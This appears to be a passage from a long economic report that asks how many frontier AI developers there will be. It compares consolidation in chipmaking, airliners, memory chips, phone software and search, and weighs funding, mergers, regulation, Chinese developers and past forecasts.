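Rising costs reduced the number of companies that make the most advanced chips from more than 20 in about 2002 to three: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A leading plant cost $1 billion to $2 billion then and costs about $20 billion now. Companies left when their own sales could no longer keep such an expensive plant full. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 as a new company, GlobalFoundries. In 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's factories. The number fell to three in 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation of chips.

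TSMC makes chips only for other companies, so it could combine the orders of firms that no longer had their own plants, such as AMD. Intel had led the industry for decades, but its next manufacturing process was years late, and TSMC passed it in about 2018, just as the field had narrowed to three companies.

At least six Western companies were building or developing jet airliners in 1960, but since 1997 only Boeing and Airbus have made the largest ones. Developing an airliner takes many years and billions of dollars, and airlines buy only a few hundred of a successful type each year.

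In the early 1970s Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas launched two very similar three-engined airliners, the TriStar and the DC-10. Lockheed needed to sell roughly 500 TriStars to break even. Airlines bought 250 TriStars and about 390 DC-10s, enough in total for one company to succeed. Lockheed left the airliner business in the early 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. In the Cournot formula, S/F was too small for both companies, but neither withdrew until both had paid the fixed cost.

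Two firms that share a market can still compete for first place. Airbus, which European manufacturers set up in 1970 with government support, first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003 and did so every year from 2019 to 2025. Newcomers have done badly. The Canadian company Bombardier spent billions on a new airliner, then handed control of the programme to Airbus in 2018 for one Canadian dollar. China's C919 began carrying passengers in 2023, more than a decade after its maker started work on it.

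### Memory chips

The number of companies making DRAM, the main working memory of computers, also fell from about 20 in the mid-1990s to three large ones, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Plants became more expensive here too, but most of the companies left during slumps. One maker's DRAM is much like another's, so customers buy on price, and a new plant takes about two years to build. When prices are high, the companies all build plants, which then open at about the same time. Prices fall below cost, and the companies with the least cash fail. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron bought Elpida the following year.

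The memory makers that survived weren't always the strongest. Hynix, now called SK Hynix, nearly collapsed in 2001, and in 2002 its board rejected a deal to sell its memory business to Micron. If the board had approved the sale, the market might have narrowed to two large makers. In early 2025 SK Hynix overtook Samsung, which had led for more than 30 years, because it was ahead in the stacked memory that AI chips need. China's CXMT has begun to take market share, so the number of large makers may rise again.

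### Phone software and web search

In 2009 Nokia's Symbian ran almost half of the smartphones sold, and BlackBerry, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Palm all had their own operating systems. By 2016 Google's Android and Apple's iOS ran more than 99 per cent of those sold. Consolidation took about seven years, less than half as long as in chipmaking, because of a strong network effect. Developers wrote apps for the systems with the most users, and users chose the systems with the most apps.

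Microsoft's spending wasn't enough to overcome this. It bought Nokia's phone business for about $7 billion in 2014, wrote off more than that a year later and eventually gave up. Microsoft's phone software worked well but lacked many popular apps.

About ten search engines competed for users in the late 1990s, including AltaVista, Lycos, Excite and Yahoo. Google attracted their users with better results. After Yahoo agreed in 2009 to use Microsoft's results, only Google and Microsoft still ran large general search indexes in English. Google handles about 90 per cent of searches worldwide.

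Default settings have helped Google keep its position in search. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion, mostly to Apple and other makers of phones and browsers, to be the default search engine. An American court ruled in 2024 that these contracts had illegally protected Google's monopoly. The court also found that in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, about 80 per cent of searches went to Bing, compared with about 6 per cent of all searches in the United States. Some of that difference is self-selection, since people who prefer Google may also prefer its browser, but a gap that large suggests that many people use whichever search engine is the default.

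### The cases compared

| Industry | Period of narrowing | Firms before and after | Main cause | Did the lead change hands afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 2012 to 2022, 10 years | Dozens to 3 large firms and many small ones | Scale and switching costs | No, but Amazon's lead has shrunk |
| Leading-edge chips | 2002 to 2018, 16 years | More than 20 to 3 | Rising fixed costs | Yes, from Intel to TSMC in about 2018 |
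| Memory chips (DRAM) | Mid-1990s to 2013, about 18 years | About 20 to 3 | Price slumps | Yes, from Samsung to SK Hynix in 2025 |
| Large passenger aircraft | 1960 to 1997, 37 years | At least 6 to 2 | Rising fixed costs | Yes, from Boeing to Airbus in 2003, then back and forth |
| Phone operating systems | 2009 to 2016, 7 years | 6 to 2 | Network effects | No |
| Web search | Late 1990s to 2009, about 11 years | About 10 to 2, one of them with 90 per cent | Better results, then default settings | No |

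The lead changed hands in all three industries where rising costs or slumps had removed most of the firms, but not in phones or search. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but a plausible reason is that high costs keep out new firms without stopping an existing rival from building a better product. Network effects and default settings hold back a rival even when its product is just as good.

If costs narrow the AI frontier to two developers, these cases suggest the two would probably keep competing for first place. A lead that rivals can no longer close would require something besides high costs, such as strong research feedback.

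### Which causes AI shares

Fixed costs are rising much faster in AI than they did in chipmaking. The price of a chip plant took about 20 years to grow tenfold, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown tenfold in about two. But AI revenue has also grown far faster than chip revenue ever did, and the number of firms depends on the ratio of fixed costs to revenue.

Followers can also catch up more easily in AI than in chipmaking. Rivals can learn little from a finished chip about how TSMC made it, and a company that skips a generation misses experience it needs for the next. China's SMIC, the strongest chipmaker outside the leading three, is several years behind, while Chinese AI developers are months behind, partly because they can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. This makes AI's fixed costs less of a barrier than their size suggests.

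AI hasn't had a slump like those in memory chips, but some of the conditions for one exist. Several developers are ordering compute a year or more ahead at the same time, and many customers can change suppliers easily. Prices are well above cost for now, but memory makers also had high margins just before their slumps.

AI developers could partly protect themselves in a slump by renting out spare chips, though many would try this at once. Some also depend on one another's spending. Anthropic provided more than a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to 熊, in *傳Anthropic為SpaceX最大客戶 佔Q3三分之一收入 豪擲萬億港元*. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but from early 2027 it can cancel on 90 days' notice. A sharp fall in Anthropic's sales could therefore hurt SpaceX almost as quickly.

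The network effects that shaped phone software are weak in AI, and default settings matter more. Google can put Gemini into Android, its search engine and office software, and Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's models in the next version of Siri. These defaults could help Google keep consumers.

The biggest difference between AI and cloud so far is that AI customers can switch suppliers more easily. Amazon's share of the cloud market took nine years to fall from 34 to 26 per cent, and it is still first, while OpenAI lost a large lead among American businesses that use Ramp in under two years. Cloud's three leading firms survived partly because their customers couldn't easily leave, so AI's leaders could change more often even if there were also three of them.

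### Where the comparisons break down

Developers replace AI models within months, whereas Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967 and is still in production. A developer therefore has little time to earn back the cost of each model, which should push weaker firms out faster. But it can also recover from a bad model more easily. Lockheed never built another airliner after the TriStar. Google fell outside the six-month limit in June 2026, but its next model put it only weeks behind the leaders by the autumn. The number of AI developers could shrink and grow again several times within one generation of aircraft.

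Cloud isn't an independent comparison either, because the same companies are in both markets. Google is a frontier developer and one of the three large cloud providers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. Synergy now counts Anthropic and OpenAI as cloud providers, and Dinsdale calls AI developers both partners and competitors of the cloud companies. If AI ends up with three or four large developers, one reason may be that each of the three large cloud companies wanted a strong model to sell, rather than that the two markets have similar economics.

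Amodei said AI also differs from these industries because, if models become able to build other models, the skills that keep newcomers out could spread through the whole economy. Cloud companies and aircraft makers never sold a product that could give customers the skills to compete with them. Patel added that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which AI would make abundant, and that few technologies spread as fast as new AI methods do. Amodei expects this spread of skills only long after AI reaches the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and newcomers would still need chips.

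Chips, aircraft and search are also a biased sample of costly industries. They come up in discussions of AI because they are famous for having few firms, so they can show how an industry becomes concentrated, but not how often costly industries do.

Carmaking is expensive, but many firms still compete in it. A new model and the plant to build it can cost billions of dollars, yet the largest carmaker, Toyota, sells only about one in eight of the world's cars. The American market went from hundreds of manufacturers in the 1900s to three dominant ones, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, which together sold about 90 per cent of new cars in the mid-1960s. Their share fell to about 40 per cent after Japanese, European and Korean companies that had grown in their home markets entered the American one. Chinese AI developers, whose customers are mostly in China, could have the same effect on an American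 duopoly, although export controls on chips hold them back in a way that Toyota never faced.

Drug companies spend an even larger part of their revenue on research, often a fifth or more. Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug, including the failures, run from about $1 billion to more than $2 billion. Yet no company has much more than 6 per cent of world sales. A heart drug can't replace a cancer drug, so a company that leads in treatments for one disease takes few customers from the leader in another.

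Sutton explained this exception in 1998. His theory of sunk costs predicts that markets stay concentrated when spending on quality wins customers, but research spending has this effect only if the same research helps a firm win customers across most of the market. Chipmaking meets this condition because phones, computers and AI systems all benefit from the same manufacturing process. General AI models are closer to chips than to drugs, since one model can write software, answer customers and review contracts.

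Specialised models such as Harvey's for legal work could still make the AI industry somewhat more like the drug industry. If customers came to prefer them, many more AI companies could earn back their research costs. Most would not be frontier developers, though, because the frontier is defined by general capability. AI could then have dozens of profitable companies but only two or three at the frontier.

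## How could funding, mergers and governments change the number of developers?

A developer with good models and willing customers can still leave the frontier if it runs out of money, another company buys it or a government blocks it. Investors and governments can also keep a developer going when its sales no longer pay for the next model.

### Outside investors or a profitable parent

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has depended on investors, but it became much less vulnerable to a shortage of funds when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the listing and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to six technology companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September, Anthropic has about $239 billion, more than three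 times what it has committed to pay suppliers over the next 12 months.

Mowshowitz notes that before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting charge that rises with the company's valuation, and its cash flow was positive.

OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. The table takes Anthropic's figures from The Tech Portal and OpenAI's from Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) and The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026). OpenAI's loss includes pay in shares, so it is larger than the adjusted figure of $10.9 billion.

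| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest fundraising | $107.3 billion, completed in November | Up to $20 billion sought, $11 billion secured |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion sought, down from $1.4 trillion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Stock market listing | 19 November 2026 | Planned for the first half of 2027 |

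Pejic thinks OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one. Investors can now buy Anthropic's shares instead, so they will want a heavy discount on OpenAI's, and a low price would bring in less cash and make the company look weaker. To raise $100 billion, for example, OpenAI would have to give new shareholders 8 per cent of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, including the new money, and 16 per cent at half that valuation.

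A discount makes raising money more expensive for OpenAI but doesn't cut off its funding. The company raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, and The Paypers reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates will lead the new round. The larger problem is how much more it needs. TechRadar's *The AI bubble could burst without killing ChatGPT* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to spend almost $280 billion more than its business brings in through 2030. OpenAI told investors that it expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026, and a shortfall would widen the gap.

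Google doesn't need to persuade new investors, but its funds are limited too. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow for a second quarter in a row, at -$9.1 billion.

A rich parent company can also decide that a frontier model isn't worth the cost. Microsoft and Amazon could afford one, yet they work mostly with other developers' models. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) explains that cloud companies can profit whether a customer uses Claude, an old version of ChatGPT or a cheap Chinese model. Google has more reason to continue because it also uses its models in its search engine and office software. OpenAI could therefore drop out of the frontier because it runs short of money, while Meta and SpaceX are more likely to drop out because their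 owners lose interest.

### What a bust would do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railroad-style bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railroad construction reached $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5 per cent of GDP, before the crash of 1873, the historian Liaquat Ahamed writes in Fortune (2026). Investors had funded more track than the traffic could support, and when they stopped lending, companies without profits could not meet their debt payments. Financiers then reorganised the bankrupt lines and combined them. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* by Kshirsagar, who runs a technology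 policy clinic at Princeton. Kshirsagar finds the same consolidation in electricity after 1932 and in telecoms after 2000.

Investors were already nervous in November 2026. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq had lost more than $4 trillion in a single week and that a fund of chip companies was down 42 per cent from its summer peak. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, adds that the shares of the big cloud companies had fallen 27 per cent and that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had risen sharply. He leaves open whether this is the turning point.

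Railroad tracks lasted for decades, so whoever bought them cheaply after a bust could keep using them. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years and concludes that newcomers couldn't build on what a bust left behind. He expects only companies that can keep buying new chips to survive, and names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. The Indian Express article *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet* is more optimistic, comparing idle data centres to the surplus fibre-optic cable of the dot-com years, which later made internet access cheap. It also predicts that scarcity will encourage developers who can work with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did.

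One to three years is a pessimistic estimate of a chip's useful life, since the large cloud companies write off servers over five or six years. But old chips are much more useful for serving customers than for training a frontier model. Cheap second-hand capacity would therefore do more to help followers and application companies than to help anyone reach the frontier.

Of Kshirsagar's four survivors, only Google clearly met the definition of a frontier developer in late 2026, so the effect of a takeover on the number of developers would depend on the buyer. If Google took over a failing Anthropic or OpenAI, the number would fall by one. If Microsoft or Amazon did so and kept funding the research, it would stay the same.

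A bust could leave room for more firms than before. If a lack of funds forced developers to cut development costs from $50 billion to $28 billion a year while customers went on spending $450 billion, the market would have room for four firms instead of three under the Cournot formula. But a developer that had run out of cash couldn't wait for that, and it would struggle to return once its researchers and customers had left. The companies with the most cash would survive, as in memory chips, even if others had better products.

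Anthropic's listing doesn't guarantee that it will be one of the surviving developers. Common Dreams reports that the company's first public filing includes $657 billion in infrastructure deals, and that it must pay $498 billion of that even if it never uses the capacity. Those contracts are an advantage, but they could cause Anthropic to fail if its revenue fell steeply.

Governments could soften the effect of a bust. *After the AI Crash* (2026), published at Vanderbilt University, proposes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud and continuing research that companies stop funding. A public cloud would lower the cost of entry, though mostly for developers well behind the frontier. Rescuing the companies would do more to keep the number of frontier developers from falling, but Scherer argues in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that a rescue would make others absorb the losses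 from the companies' gamble. Without a rescue, a severe bust would probably leave fewer frontier developers for several years.

### Stakes, supply contracts and hired teams

The largest technology companies already own parts of their rivals. In June 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Fortune (2026) estimated that Amazon held a percentage stake in the mid-to-high teens, worth $135 billion to $160 billion. Google held about 14 per cent, and a contract prevents it from holding much more. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC were the buyers in November's private sale.

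These investors have good reasons to keep Anthropic in business. Google would lose a stake worth more than $100 billion and a large buyer of its chips if Anthropic failed. Chip companies benefit from selling to several developers, because a single buyer could force down their prices. Google's stake also slightly weakens its incentive to compete with Anthropic. If Google wins a customer who would have brought Anthropic $100 in profit, it loses $14 through its Anthropic shares.

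The same companies could also harm Anthropic. In 2025, 47 per cent of its sales went through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Cloud providers can also see some of Anthropic's prices and contract terms. When chips are scarce, Google has to choose between selling them to Anthropic and using them for Gemini. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that relying on so few partners could reduce its access to compute.

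Kshirsagar goes further and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate partners of the companies that own their infrastructure. If that were true, there would already be fewer independent frontier developers than labs. But The Tech Portal reports that, under the terms of Anthropic's listing, its seven founders share 50.1 per cent of the votes, so nobody can take the company over without their consent. Anthropic also buys compute from several competing suppliers, so a supplier that cut it off would lose those sales to its competitors.

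Big companies can absorb a developer without buying it. In March 2024, Inflection AI released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection still existed, but it no longer competed at the frontier. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, and Amazon made one with Adept, a company that built AI agents.

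Mergers can also save developers. xAI had far less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic when SpaceX took it over, but its parent raised $85.7 billion in a stock market listing in June, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). So far, large stakes have probably raised the number of frontier developers by funding Anthropic and OpenAI, while deals to hire companies' staff have removed some that might have become frontier developers.

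### What merger authorities have allowed

Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have studied these partnerships closely but have not undone any of the main ones.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on AI partnerships in January 2025. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, reads it as a guide to cases the government could bring, because it explains how developers that trade shares for cloud computing become tied to companies they might otherwise displace. The FTC has reportedly been looking into Microsoft's AI and cloud practices. The Department of Justice proposed that a court make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, as a remedy in the search antitrust case, but dropped the idea in March 2025.

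The European Commission can review a deal only if one company gains lasting control of another. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft had not gained such control of OpenAI. It regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, but Inflection's sales in Europe were too small for an automatic review. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine the deal anyway, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that such referrals were unlawful.

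Britain's merger test is broader, because "material influence" over a company is enough for a review. The CMA found in 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. It had already decided that it could not review Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, in Amazon's case partly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. Those sales are almost certainly above the current threshold of £100 million, since even 1 per cent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 would be well over that amount.

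An open merger between two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would therefore face review in all three places, and the authorities would have strong grounds to block it. But American, European and British rules all let a rival buy a failing firm if the firm would otherwise leave the market and no other buyer would harm competition less. The FTC allowed Boeing to buy McDonnell Douglas in 1997 partly because McDonnell Douglas was no longer a serious competitor in airliners. Merger law would therefore protect the number of developers less in the bust that Wheeler fears than in good times.

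Some evidence makes early action hard to justify. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the number of developers offering the best model available at some price level rose from two to eight in three years. The paper still urges authorities to examine partnerships as well as acquisitions, because remedies become difficult once a market has concentrated.

### A separate Chinese developer

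Merger law and Western investors matter much less to developers in China. American companies don't offer their leading models there, and Chinese rules require public AI services to register with the government, so a Chinese developer can have a large home market even without customers abroad.

That market brings in little money for now. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. According to Epoch, the money comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for companies and governments, licences, and extra sales of cloud services and advertising. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* attributes the difference from Western markets partly to Chinese companies' use of free or cheap offers to attract customers.

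If that ratio held in the third quarter of 2026, the six firms together earned about $2.7 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on research compute. By the Cournot formula, that could support two developers if each spent a tenth as much as Anthropic, but none if each spent as much as Anthropic. China has more than two because parent companies such as Alibaba fund some of them and investors fund others. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January. The government also supports the industry, including through a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) set up in 2024. Funding from the stock market is less secure, since China's main index of technology companies fell 40 per cent in under four months in 2026, according to Common Dreams.

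American export controls limit how much computing Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which holds chips equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. It projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. That is growth of about 1.6-fold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic's compute spending. Chinese developers also use many smaller data centres and rent chips abroad, so one site doesn't show how much computing they have in total.

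Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, is short of the stacked memory they need, and its chips do less computing per gigabyte than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while its lead in computing per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an overall lead of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei's long-term solution, a design that stacks circuits vertically, will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

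Chinese developers can still train models on domestic chips, at a higher cost. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used to train new ones. The US government could also loosen its export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

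By withholding chips, export controls make it harder for a Chinese developer to stay within six months of the leaders. But they also give the Chinese government a strong reason to fund a domestic developer indefinitely, since it can't rely on American suppliers. Strong controls therefore make it likely that China will always have an advanced developer, though one less likely to be at the frontier.

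This changes what "two developers" could mean in the 2030s. The table compares four possible outcomes, assuming some Western customers, such as governments and banks, can't use Chinese models.

| Outcome | Frontier developers worldwide | Frontier models those customers can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Two American developers, with the best Chinese one eight months behind | 2 | 2 |
| One American and one Chinese developer | 2 | 1 |
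| Two American developers and one Chinese | 3 | 2 |
| One American developer, with the best Chinese one eight months behind | 1 | 1 |

If two countries each had one frontier company, that would count as a two-developer frontier, but each company could be close to a monopoly at home. In the third outcome, the world would have three frontier developers, but an American bank would have only two to choose from.

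### Regulation and public buying

Complying with rules for frontier models usually has a fixed cost. A developer has to test its model, write reports and employ security staff whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose compliance costs $500 million a year, enough to pay a thousand people $500,000 each. That is about 2 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on research compute in late 2026, but more than half the revenue of a developer earning less than $1 billion a year. In late 2025, every specialised developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic was earning less than that, according to Epoch AI (2026).

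Legislators have tried to protect small companies from the burden of regulation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU's strictest rules for general models apply mainly to those that needed an enormous amount of computing to train. Any developer that reaches the frontier will still have to pay to comply, but compliance costs are too small, compared with development costs of tens of billions of dollars, to reduce the number of developers from three to two by themselves.

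Release approval could matter more, because it delays releases. If a government held every American model for the same 60 days, the order of the American developers wouldn't change. A Chinese developer outside the rule would appear two months closer to the frontier, as long as it didn't rely on copying the American models. With that delay, Kimi K3 would have been about 2.5 to 3.5 months behind instead of 4.4 to 5.3. Approval would favour large firms if it depended on lawyers and contacts in government, or if an official could delay one company and quickly approve another.

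Limits on construction also favour companies that have already built data centres over those that need new sites to catch up. Governors and governors-elect in nine American states have promised or imposed a pause on new data centres, which The Indian Express says has stalled 41 per cent of planned American capacity. A general slowdown in the growth of compute would also increase the time followers take to match the leaders.

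Governments that buy AI have the opposite interest, because a single supplier could raise its prices or refuse a task. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded early frontier AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. NASA benefited from a similar approach after it hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts. Boeing received the larger contract, but SpaceX began regular flights in 2020, while Boeing's capsule had serious faults on its first crewed flight in 2024.

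The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses shows that governments can also reduce the number of suppliers. By June 2026, American officials had flagged Anthropic as a national supply-chain risk and the Pentagon had ended its contracts with the company. Particle News reports that Anthropic was challenging this in court. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and a $200 million contract would pay for less than two days of its computing, so losing one government customer was far from enough to force it out of frontier development.

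For the same reason, ordinary contracts of this size can't keep a weak developer at the frontier. A government that wanted to ensure a second supplier would have to pay a developer billions of dollars a year, provide its computing power or guarantee its debts. The United States might do this if only one American developer remained and that developer refused military work.

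## What have forecasters predicted, and how have they fared?

No published forecast of how many developers will be at the frontier in the 2030s gives a date, a test for who counts and a probability for each number. Amodei's "three, maybe four" has none of these. The nearest substitutes are a few questions on forecasting sites, a projection of how many models will pass a compute threshold, some scenarios without probabilities, and many confident statements in 2026 about which companies had already won.

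### Metaculus on the number of labs

In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred asked users of Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts and scores them afterwards, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* The median forecast was 5.2 labs when 27 people had answered. It rose to 5.6 with 52 forecasters in September 2025 and to 6 with 67 that November.

Their frontier labs weren't the same as frontier developers under the six-month test. On the same day, Metaculus opened a companion question about a joint promise by labs to constrain their AI. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, lists the frontier labs of April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them if they used about ten times more training compute, so a lab's place on the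 list seems to have depended on compute rather than the quality of its models.

This was a fairly low bar. Two weeks earlier, PeterWildeford (2023) had asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, which forecasters put at 85 per cent. It resolved yes on 6 September 2023, probably because of Falcon 180B, which an institute in Abu Dhabi released that day. If the three questions shared a definition and none of the original four labs had dropped out, at least five already qualified by then, so six in 2025 would be almost no change. By the six-month test, though, OpenAI was the only frontier developer at the end of 2023.

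With less than two months to go, the middle half of the forecasts on Metaculus still ranged from 4.6 to 8.1 labs. The industry could hardly change that much in two months, so the forecasters were probably disagreeing about which labs counted. By the six-month test, three labs qualified on 31 December 2025 (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic). Three is below that range, but this doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong about their own question.

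A later Metaculus question, *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), covers labs that become leading labs within two years of their founding.

| New leading labs before 2030 | 24 forecasters | 33 forecasters, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| 2 or 3 | 36.4% | 44.9% |
| 4 or 5 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| 6 or more | 4.1% | 3.1% |

Both groups put the chance that three or fewer new labs would reach the frontier by 2030 at about 85 per cent. xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, were within six months of the frontier at the end of 2024, so they may already count towards that total, if the question includes labs founded before it opened. The question doesn't count labs that fall behind, so three new labs could reach the frontier by 2030 while four older ones left it.

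Manifold traders also gave a 47 per cent chance that any two top AI labs would merge by the end of 2027. That looks too high now, since competition authorities would probably object unless one of the two were failing.

### Models above a compute threshold

Some forecasts suggest the field will be crowded. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that by 2030 more than 200 notable models would have used over 10^26 operations (individual calculations) in training. xAI's Grok-3 was the first known model to pass that threshold, in February 2025.

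Epoch AI estimated how large the biggest training run would be each year, how many notable models would be published, and how compute would be spread among them. It then varied its assumptions to get two more extreme scenarios.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 operations by 2030 | Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
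| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

The third column counts models above a fixed compute threshold, which falls further behind the frontier each year. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in five years. A model that just passed 10^26 operations in 2030 would have used about a two-thousandth of the leader's compute. If methods also became 2.8 times as efficient each year, as in the earlier lag formula, its developer would be about three years behind. Similarly, the count of 16 labs that had passed GPT-4 by late 2024 measures how many had reached a fixed level, not how many were at the frontier.

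The last column is closer to a count of the frontier, but it still overstates the number of developers there. By the same formula, a developer needs more than a quarter of the leader's compute to stay within six months, but the column includes models trained with as little as a tenth. It also counts models, and one developer may train several.

Epoch AI's conservative scenario comes closest to a frontier with only two developers. It assumes that progress disappoints, investment stalls once the clusters under construction are finished, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. Most arguments for a duopoly assume instead that AI succeeds and costs keep rising.

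### The argument for a stable pair

In a 2024 forum thread about whether Anthropic had promised investors not to push the frontier, a commenter described how the frontier could settle at two developers and stay there:

1. A newcomer has to spend something like $10 billion to build a model that could compete for first place.
2. The two leaders have high margins and better models that they haven't released.
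3. When the newcomer gets close, they cut their prices or release what they were holding back, and the newcomer ends up third.
4. Nobody has a reason to buy the third-best model, so the newcomer goes bankrupt. Other companies can see this coming and don't try.

The commenter compared the market to processors, with Intel and AMD, and phone software, with Apple and Google. Somebody asked why it wouldn't end with one firm, and suggested that large corporate buyers might buy enough from a second firm to keep it in business. IBM did something similar when it insisted on a second maker for the Intel processors in its personal computers, which helped AMD get a licence to make them in the early 1980s.

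Buyers might stop at two suppliers because a third adds little protection against outages. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Adding a second supplier cuts the time a customer has no service from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and adding a third cuts it to about 0.01 per cent. Customers would therefore pay far more to keep the second supplier in business than to keep a third.

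Buyers in 2026 did behave somewhat like this. In Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said a single dominant lab was the bigger worry, since government customers have to shop around. In Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, the head of a sales-software start-up cited cost and not wanting to depend on one developer as reasons for moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI. Menlo's estimates also fit the fourth step fairly well, since they put the two companies' combined share of business spending on API access at 86 per cent.

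The deterrence part of the argument has held up less well. Anthropic did hold back a much stronger model in the spring of 2026, and it now spends roughly $10 billion a quarter on compute. Yet Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Meta had put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run Meta's AI effort, and that SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor. The threat of bankruptcy deters a start-up much more than it deters a company with revenue from advertising or rockets. A reply in the thread also objected that Nvidia would rather sell 66 training clusters than two, and that governments won't trust one another's models. But national developers would mostly be well behind the frontier because they lack compute.

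### Gahntz's four scenarios

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), published in December by a senior fellow at Mozilla, sorts possible futures by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. It doesn't try to pick one of them.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI: models get cheap, like medicines whose patents have expired, and many companies catch up | Brent Crude AI: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only a few very large companies can produce them |
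| **Models not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers: general models are much the same, and lasting leads appear in fields where private data matters | Big AI: each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last |

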